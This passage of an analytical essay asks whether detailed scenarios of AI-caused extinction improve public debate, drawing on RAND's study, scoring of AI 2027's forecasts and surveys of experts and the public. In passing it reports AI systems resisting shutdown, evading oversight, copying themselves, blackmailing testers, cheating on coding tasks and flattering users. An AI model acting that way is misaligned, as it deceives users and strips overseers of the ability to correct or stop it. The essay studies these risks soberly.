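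The most surprising result concerned the climate. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because some people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but says AI's role in causing it is unclear.

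In all three cases, the team decided that an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Experts can investigate each of these separately. A robotics engineer can estimate how long a data centre would run without staff, and an inspector can ask whether anyone would notice a factory producing huge amounts of an unusual gas. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics, all of which would be useful even if AI never tried to harm anyone.

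The study's parts will also go out of date at different speeds. The estimate of how many people a nuclear war would kill depends on warheads, weather and agriculture, so better AI changes it very little. The judgement about whether AI could start such a war may change quickly. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports RAND's conclusion that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. RAND also concluded that this could change if governments gave AI a part in the decision or an AI gained unauthorised access. Anyone relying on the study in late 2026 should therefore recheck the safeguards before redoing the ash calculations.

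Other experts still reach different conclusions about nuclear war. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a study in *The Lancet* that lists malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century, though with a low likelihood. Because RAND gives its reasons, the two sides can discuss specific questions, such as how much ash the fires would produce and how much farmland would remain usable.

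*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, which works on threats to humanity's survival, objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should keep to these three methods. The objection matters because no number of failed scenarios could prove the hypothesis, and one convincing scenario would disprove it. RAND also found that the methods could work better together, for example if nuclear strikes followed a pandemic, so judging them one at a time may make extinction look harder than it is.

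The Observatory's second objection is that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. We can't infer from this how many deaths an AI would need to cause, since the Dutch were already fighting an invading army that could have bombed other cities. But the general point is right. RAND tested the final step of a pathway, and most accounts of losing control put the decisive step much earlier.

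Several readers defended RAND, arguing that it had deliberately chosen a narrow question, and asked the Observatory for a concrete counterexample. The Observatory admitted that its picture of an AI manipulating people's beliefs was speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it. Experts can test claims about producing a gas much more easily than claims about persuading a society, so a review like this will tend to be most rigorous about the physical steps, even if the political ones matter more.

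RAND also concluded that extinction was not plausible in its three cases unless somebody intended it. That conclusion doesn't refute Critch's "production web", in which companies use up the resources people need without wanting anyone dead, because RAND did not examine anything like it.

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Some people who expect a catastrophe reply that the details are irrelevant. An amateur playing Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict a single move, since predicting Carlsen's moves would require being as good as he is. They argue that we can likewise expect to lose to a superintelligent AI without knowing how it would win, and that refuting one suggested method only shows that it would choose another.

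The argument is right that an outcome can be far more certain than any particular route to it. It also explains why a long debate about one exotic weapon seldom changes anybody's mind. But our confidence in Carlsen comes from evidence. Chess players have ratings based on their past results, and the usual formula gives the expected score of a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent as

1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)) ≈ 0.003,

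or about three points in a thousand games. There is no comparable record of contests between humanity and a superintelligent AI.

The rating also applies only to games in which both players start with the same pieces. If Carlsen had to begin without his queen and both rooks, the amateur's chances would be much better. An AI that people can still switch off, and that needs them to run its power stations, starts with a similar handicap. RAND's four requirements are partly a list of what such an AI lacks. People who accept the chess argument usually think a superintelligent AI would be clever enough to acquire these things, while sceptics think experiments, factories and persuasion take time however clever the planner is. They disagree about how far intelligence can replace resources, and nobody can settle that without discussing particular cases.

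The argument also assumes that an AI would have aims that bring it into conflict with people. That is a separate step in the pathway, and Carlsen's skill at chess has no bearing on it. Even people who were certain they would lose a fair contest with an AI would want to know which resources to keep from it.

Dubber and Lazar make the related complaint, in their paper on military cyber agents, that much of the literature on losing control shows only that a catastrophe is "conceivable" and gives no guidance about what to do. They apply this to attempts to multiply conditional probabilities as well as to abstract arguments. The criticism is fair in both cases, since people can assign a probability to a step without identifying which machine would fail or who could repair it. They also think such arguments leave people free to conclude that, unless AI suddenly leaps ahead, they can wait for clearer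 signs before acting. Waiting would be a mistake if the clear signs came after the last chance to intervene, as they do in several of the accident stories. A detailed pathway can at least show people which signs to look for while there is still time.

### What would count as evidence against it

Mechanize, a company that wants to use AI to automate work, makes a harsher criticism in its reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems built with present methods would develop strange aims and kill everyone once they were powerful enough. Mechanize says this theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes no testable predictions about the weaker systems that come first.

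Mechanize points out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting. The book's defenders answer that a system too weak to take over would gain nothing by trying, so its good behaviour means little. Mechanize compares this reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies are consistent with a plan to poison everyone, but Mechanize argues that nobody should believe in such a plan without specific evidence.

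Suppose, using invented numbers, that today's models would have a 95 per cent chance of behaving well in ordinary use if they had dangerous hidden aims, and a 99 per cent chance if they did not. Seeing good behaviour should then multiply the odds of hidden aims by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which barely changes them. Seeing bad behaviour should multiply the odds by 0.05/0.01, or 5. The defenders are therefore right that good behaviour is weak evidence against hidden aims, but their argument works only if they accept that bad behaviour is more likely under their theory and say in advance what kind they expect.

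Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of bad behaviour, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or flattered their users. Mechanize replies that humans do all of these things, so the cases fit the theory that AI learns human motives at least as well as the theory that it learns alien ones. This is a reasonable objection to calling the motives alien, but a weaker objection to the claim that AI is dangerous, because a powerful system with ordinary human ambition could also be hard to control.

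One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, so a detailed story alone evidently doesn't make an argument testable. Some of the story's steps must also happen early enough for people to observe them, and a sceptic must not already expect those steps. *AI 2027* does better because it depends on many copies of a system sharing a lasting aim, which researchers can look for in existing systems. The attack on Hugging Face has already provided some mixed evidence about this.

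Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI council on serious risks, told the Associated Press, in an article published by ABC News, that doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help AI companies recruit. The companies may well have that motive, but it doesn't settle whether a particular pathway would work. A security researcher could say which step of a cyberattack would fail if the people warning of it have set out the steps.

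### Why any one story is almost certainly wrong

Paul Christiano, whose account of faulty measurement appeared among the accident stories, has argued that any concrete story about AI is almost certainly wrong. This is true because a chain of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. It also gives careful researchers a reason not to publish such stories, since a critic can always find a detail that won't happen and treat the whole warning as refuted. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were not acting responsibly, said in September 2026 that he needed to explain better how AI would end humanity. He added that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", ABC News reports.

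A scenario that is wrong overall can still contain correct claims. Suppose a scenario makes 20 independent claims, each with a 90 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, but we should expect 18 of them to be true. A reader who marks the whole scenario as right or wrong will usually mark it wrong and miss most of what they could learn from it. Scoring each claim separately is more useful, and people have now done this for several scenarios.

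### How the scenarios have scored

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* came out in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and correctly predicted that many people would talk to chatbots. It was less accurate about the effects. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than the scenario suggested.

*AI 2027* is easier to score because it contains more numbers. In February 2026 the writers marked their own work in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They expressed the result as a pace, where 100 per cent means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 50 per cent means it is moving half as fast. Their overall figure was about 65 per cent. Some of the individual results were as follows:

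| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85 per cent | 74.5 per cent |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

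The writers judged that most of their descriptions, as opposed to their numbers, were on schedule. For example, AI agents appeared in 2025, and programmers began to use them heavily while most people used them little. Some of these predictions were easy, such as that companies would write documents setting out how their models should behave, which they were already doing when the scenario came out.

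The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the writers averaged within each category first to keep these from dominating. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They also found an error in a graph they had published of how long a programming task AI could complete. Nobody could have found this error if the scenario had been vaguer. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace shown in the faulty graph but at 104 per cent of the pace their model had actually implied.

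The speed-up that AI gives to AI research scored lowest, at 17 per cent, mainly because the writers had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. The amount of help was growing at roughly the rate they had expected, but from a lower starting point. The speed-up is hard to score because nobody can observe it directly, and the later part of the scenario depends on it more than on any other measure.

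*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier outside review from the autumn of 2025, found that the predictions for the middle of that year had come true about one month late. A delay of one month in five is a pace of roughly 80 per cent, so the writers judged their predictions more harshly than this reviewer did. But the writers also chose which predictions to score and how to combine them, and it would be better for someone else to do both.

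The team uses the pace to adjust its dates. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI advances from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the same events would come about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. This method assumes that everything in the scenario runs late by the same proportion. The team expected slower growth in computing power, and after allowing for it arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

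By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to 70 to 90 per cent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update (2026)*, by the same team. Part of the rise came from dropping the old predictions about test scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. The largest error concerned how prominent AI would be in public opinion, although the team suspected that it had picked a poor survey question. In the scenario, the Chinese government also brings the country's AI companies together by mid-2026, but the team had seen no sign of this.

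The August review also covered the scenario's prediction that the leading company could by then protect itself against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The team doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached that level, because neither was secure against current AI agents. The scenario therefore looks too optimistic about security, which a single figure for the pace of progress does not show.

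Then, in November, the most important measure, how much AI was speeding up AI progress, moved ahead of the scenario. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had sped up progress about 1.7 times, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

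A result that had less than a 4 per cent chance under the model is strong evidence that something is wrong with the model, unless METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but could not reach a firm conclusion. They could see how badly the model had done only because they had published a probability. The result also undermines the practice of moving every date by the same proportion, since progress had been behind the scenario on most measures and was suddenly ahead on this one.

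The team's expected dates have changed a good deal as a result. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. By November, all the forecasters on the team thought an AI that could replace a company's researchers, a harder task, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development.

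In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, puts the chance of this below 50 per cent, though not far below. He also thinks many people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing their progress. On this view, some of the change in forecast dates reflects how slowly forecasters respond to evidence, as well as how fast AI is improving.

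People have also scored *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard (2026)* divides the series into eight major predictions and rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later.

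### The steps that nobody has scored

Nearly all these results concern what AI can do and when, and they are much weaker evidence about whether a catastrophe would follow. *AI 2027* has a hopeful ending and a fatal one, and both follow from the same events up to late 2027. Every correct prediction about 2025 or 2026 therefore supports the two endings equally.

The same is true of disagreements between people. An optimist and a pessimist might both expect AI to take over most programming in 2027, and if it did, that would not show which of them was right about the risk. Accurate forecasts of capabilities are a reason to trust the writers' judgement about technology, but they give only indirect support to the writers' views about what a misaligned system would want or how generals would respond to its advice, because those questions require different knowledge.

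A few of the scored predictions do concern safety, and these were hard to mark. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". AI Futures Project called this only a possible counterexample, because the scenario had excluded cases in which users encouraged the behaviour, and users had encouraged some of Grok's.

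Nobody will be able to check a prediction of human extinction, because no one would be alive to do so if it came true. Checking the steps just before extinction would be little more useful, because people would already have lost the ability to act on the result. Experts can more usefully test predictions about earlier steps, such as whether copies of a system develop a common aim, whether they hide it from their developers, and whether a company stops when its own staff find signs of sabotage. OpenAI's pause after the attack on Hugging Face is slight evidence against the scenario's account of how a company would respond, but OpenAI faced an easier decision than the scenario's committee, and no company has yet faced the harder one.

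## Whether detail brings more people into the debate

Advocates of detail argue that people who aren't specialists can't judge a danger, or help prevent it, until they can picture it. Someone who hears only that "AI could kill us all" can judge the claim by little more than whether they trust the speaker. A nurse who hears that an AI system might help somebody release a virus can ask who would notice the first patients.

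This argument combines three effects. Detail might attract attention, so that more people hear about the risk. It might improve understanding, so that they can explain how the harm would come about and say which step they doubt. It might also lead them to contribute, for example with a correction or a scenario of their own. These effects need separate evidence because one can occur without another. For example, millions of people can see a warning without being able to explain it, and one well-informed critic can improve a scenario that hardly anyone has read.

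### A warning without a story

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were gambling with everyone's lives. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that his warning had more than 150 million views two days later.

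His former colleagues backed him publicly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, as saying that Coxon was correct and that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within a decade. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" AI development.

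Earlier warnings of the same kind had reached far fewer people. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. The passages Lichtenberg quotes from these two are as general as Coxon's, so detail probably doesn't explain the difference in reach.

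Lichtenberg suggests two other explanations. By September most Americans opposed the rapid building of data centres, which made them more willing to listen to a warning about AI. There may also have been an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

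Forlini adds a third explanation, the attack on Hugging Face, which had given people a tangible example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. If that is right, detail did help, but people already had it from a real event, so Coxon's posts didn't have to supply it.

People quickly complained that the warnings were vague. Axios' editors told readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", although they thought members of Congress needed to know about them. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) tried to apply the usual definition of risk, which multiplies hazard by exposure and vulnerability. He could say that all human lives were exposed, but objected that "AI" was far too imprecise to count as a hazard.

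Other critics wanted a different kind of detail. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and asked for proof of specific negligence, so that somebody could correct it. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini wanted emails or screenshots, and also a remedy, because a friend who covers the arts had asked what people were supposed to do. Coxon did write in his sixth post, which the blogger paddo quotes in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

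A detailed pathway would have answered Benthall's question and helped answer the arts reporter's, since it would show where people could intervene. It would not have helped Lorenz or Krietzberg, who were asking what the companies had already done wrong, because a story about the future contains no evidence of that.

Coxon admitted that he found specific scenarios hard to convey, and news organisations tried to describe them. The day after his posts, Axios published Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which answered the question "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" Scripps News published Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) on 17 September, and the Associated Press followed with its own list on 23 September. The Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* offered five scenarios.

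Some of these answers were not very detailed. In Scribner's main example, a rogue AI evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown, then develops weapons, attacks infrastructure or centralises power. The example doesn't explain how the AI would do any of this. The Associated Press article, which ABC News carried, was more useful because it drew on RAND's study of extinction. It noted, for example, that humans still oversaw and carried out the biological attack in RAND's scenario.

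The case shows that a warning can attract enormous attention without describing how the harm would happen, and that requests for detail may follow. It is weaker evidence that attention creates lasting demand for detail, because news organisations publish explainers about almost any story this popular.

It also drew responses from people who think the whole subject is a distraction. Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, called doomsday arguments "sci-fi" that helps AI companies recruit, and thinks they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, is more sympathetic to Coxon, whose posts revealed how people at the two companies think. But Marcus considers much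 of what Coxon said speculative, and argues that a constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's real risks worse.

If Guerrero-Saade is right about recruitment, exciting stories could draw more people into AI companies rather than into a debate about them. Coxon's case fits this argument poorly, because he left his job and, as Forlini notes, reportedly gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before the company was expected to go public. But it doesn't refute the argument, because the colleagues who publicly agreed with him were still working at Anthropic when they did so.

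### What AI experts know

Many people who build AI lack a clear picture of the danger. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

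Field asked respondents how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The table gives the share who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

| Idea | Unfamiliar to |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33 per cent |
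| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58 per cent |
| Instrumental convergence | 63 per cent |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77 per cent |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who said they knew it fairly well or well. The share is still strikingly low, since many arguments about losing control of AI depend on this idea.

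People who knew less about AI safety were also less worried. Of those unfamiliar with scalable oversight, 41 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15 per cent of those familiar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The survey can't establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The relationship was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

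Most of the experts surveyed were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 per cent agreed with the idea it names, that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. A detailed scenario could convey this idea without the term. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4 tries to avoid a shutdown so that it can continue its research. A reader who does not know the term can still object that a real system might not behave that way.

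Field's sample was small, and only about one in ten of the people contacted replied. Those who did may have been unusually interested in safety, which would mean that unfamiliarity was more common than Field found. It may have fallen since, because the subject received much more attention in 2026.

Field also tested whether reading changed the experts' minds. Each was randomly assigned one of four texts:

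- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarises fears about alignment
- a well-known warning by Bill Joy about other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

Worry about catastrophe rose slightly overall, but Field found no significant difference between the texts. Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing. When Field asked what was implausible about the reading, one respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

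This is some evidence that a vivid story is not especially good at persuading experts. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the test could have detected only a large difference. The texts also differed in author, subject and tone, and Field did not test whether anyone understood the arguments better afterwards.

### What warnings do to an audience

The largest experiments on the general public tested whether extinction stories distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or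 about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only their content would differ.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but participants remained more concerned about present harms. Results were mixed on whether the headlines distracted people from those harms. In the first experiment, the headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not replicate that result.

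Hoes and Gilardi therefore have fairly good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out readers' other worries. Governments and funders may behave differently, since they have limited budgets and staff. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave this question open.

Campaigners have a different worry, that warnings about extinction don't move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk scored lowest overall, though it came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

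Despite its title, the study compared messages on different subjects, not messages with different levels of detail. A message about losing your job is more personal than one about extinction, but it needn't contain any more steps. The method also measures only the messages' relative strength, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade people who saw it alone. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than signing a petition or contacting a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, so they had good reason to care about what mobilises people, but they did not measure what people understood.

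A public event at Harvard in March 2026 gave newcomers a detailed account of AI risk. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent about 50 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin and then the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, they gave an average of 50.5 per cent before the event and 56.9 per cent after it.

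| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 per cent | None |
| Moderate | 31 | 39 per cent | 10 per cent |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Self-described expert | 10 | None | 20 per cent |

The newcomers may have learned arguments that the experts already knew, or they may have been easier to persuade. We can't tell which from the survey because nobody tested what the audience had learned. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after little more than an hour. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether they now understood the arguments on both sides or had mostly heard a persuasive speaker. There was no control group, the speaker helped write the study, and people who attend a talk with such a title are not a typical audience.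 The sample of experts was also small, so the 20 per cent who lowered their estimates were only two people.

The closest thing to a test of detail covers topics other than AI accidents and misuse. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps people imagine themselves in a specific future affected by a policy. The tool supplies the events and physical details, and the participant adds a personal point of view and emotions. For satellite cybersecurity, the tool changed attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations more than a standard short account did, a moderate effect. For science funding, the difference was only 0.16.

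Some participants in the study of science funding disputed the details. One rejected a 14-month wait for treatment as unrealistic, and others accepted that waits can be long but denied that science funding was the reason. This is a drawback for a campaigner, since a specific claim gives people something to reject. But it is encouraging for informed debate, because these participants identified a specific step they doubted and could say why, as advocates of detail hope people will.

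None of these studies isolates the effect of detail on how people think about AI risk, so the claim that detail improves public understanding is plausible but untested. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) also had one group read articles about severe risks, but mainly to check that a single reading session could change opinions. A proper test would describe one danger to some people in general terms and to others as a pathway, using the same writer, length and tone. The researchers would then ask everyone to explain how the harm happens and to find a mistake planted in the argument, and would ask again some weeks later.

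### From readers to contributors

*AI 2027* is the best case for studying whether detail draws contributions to the debate, because it asked for them. Jasmine Sun, who interviewed Kokotajlo for *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, describes the scenario as so viral that it became an event in itself. She doubts many of its predictions but values the conversation it started. As a journalist, she depends on writing by knowledgeable people that non-specialists can read, and she says there isn't much of it.

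Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *AI 2027* won brief media attention but little public engagement, because people underestimate exponential growth and so find the story unrealistic. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not test the scenario on anyone.

The clearest contributions came before publication. More than 100 people commented on the draft, including congressional staff and researchers at Washington think tanks. The writers felt unsure about politics and asked these people about it. They could correct a detailed draft even if they knew little about machine learning. But they were invited, and many already worked on AI policy, so this is better evidence that detail helps different kinds of specialists talk to each other than that it brings in the public.

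After publication, the team held a contest for other people's scenarios. About 15 people entered, very few given how many had heard of the original scenario. Kokotajlo thought most of the entries were poor. In one, life went on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of its data centre and took over. In another, a speech by the Pope led the world to adopt global governance.

Criticism is easier to contribute, and *AI 2027* received plenty of it. A user of the forum LessWrong, for example, found errors in the team's forecasting model. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critique by a management scholar at the University of Tunis, came from well outside the usual circle. It attributes to *AI 2027* the view that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But the scenario also has an ending in which people keep control,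 and its writers present the scenario as one of many possible futures. Kokotajlo says readers sometimes think the team is more confident than it is. A detailed story can evidently draw someone into the debate without giving them an accurate idea of what its writers believe.

Kokotajlo suggests easier ways to take part. People can accept *AI 2027* up to the point where they disagree and then write their own continuation, or they can spend three hours writing a short scenario and compare it with other people's. He would most like to hear from optimists who can explain in detail how things will go well and from employees of AI companies, rather than from outsiders. He says many of these employees expect something like *AI 2027* but are too busy making it happen to write about it.

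## Whether detail builds shared understanding

Advocates of detailed pathways also hope to build shared understanding. This could mean that people agree about how likely a catastrophe is or, more modestly, that they still disagree but know which step they disagree about. It could also mean common knowledge that people take the danger seriously, where everyone does, everyone knows that everyone does, and so on. One kind can exist without the others. For example, two governments might hold the same estimate but keep it secret from each other, and two researchers might understand each other perfectly while their estimates differ a hundredfold.

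### Why private agreement may not be enough

Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, are each training a model that could escape human control. To use invented numbers, a company that knows about the danger values a joint pause at 10, and values carrying on at 6 whatever its rival does. Pausing alone is worth 0, because the company loses its customers while the rival's model remains just as dangerous. The company should therefore pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to pause, since a 60 per cent chance of 10 is worth 6.

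A safety researcher now sends both companies the same evidence of the danger in separate, private letters. Alder believes the evidence but thinks there is only an even chance that Birch got a letter too. Without one, Birch would carry on. Alder therefore carries on, and Birch does the same for the same reason, even though both would have preferred to pause together.

Suppose Alder then learns from a supplier that Birch did get a letter. This doesn't help, because Birch still sees an even chance that Alder knows nothing, so Birch carries on. Alder can work this out and carries on as well. Each further private message would still leave one of them unsure what the other knows. But if the researcher presents the evidence to both chief executives in the same room, each sees the other hear it, and that doubt is removed.

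Common knowledge makes a joint pause possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each company expects the other to carry on, carrying on is still the sensible choice. And if a company would do best by carrying on while its rival paused, the two would need an enforceable agreement.

Detail matters because both executives might agree that "the model is dangerous" while imagining different dangers. Alder's executive might picture someone stealing the model and plan tighter security, while Birch's might picture the model deceiving its developers and plan to stop training it. If the researcher describes the steps that would lead to harm, the executives can agree on which event should trigger a pause. But a longer description also gives them more to dispute. If Birch's executive dismisses one of the steps in front of everyone, it becomes common knowledge that Birch is unconvinced.

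Critch and Tsimerman give a similar reason for publishing their stories of human extinction. They argue that preventing extinction requires some common knowledge that it is plausible, whether a central authority coordinates the effort or people coordinate among themselves. Even when everyone privately finds a scenario believable, raising it can seem "fantastical or aberrant". They also expect large institutions to need some public support to act.

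Their argument is more convincing for rivals than for prevention in general, since a power company can repair its own lines without knowing what anyone else believes. They also give no evidence that detailed stories create common knowledge better than short statements do. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited AI researchers, signed a one-sentence public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Anyone who read it could see that respected scientists were worried and that other readers could see this too. The statement did not say how extinction would happen, which the detailed stories are meant to explain.

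*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann in which common knowledge can also lead to agreement about probabilities. If perfectly rational people start with the same prior probabilities, and their rationality and current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be identical. But real people rarely start with the same priors, and a study of AI risk suggests that this matters a great deal.

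### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Some critics suspected that the superforecasters had not spent long enough on the arguments about AI.

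The institute tested this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants were in two groups, a sceptical one of nine superforecasters and two specialists, and a concerned one of eleven AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Everyone estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

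Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other group. In these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that would change their minds. Most of the sceptics also questioned outside experts on AI risk.

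The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The concerned group's estimate therefore went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. Argument probably explains little of even this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, and their average fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent.

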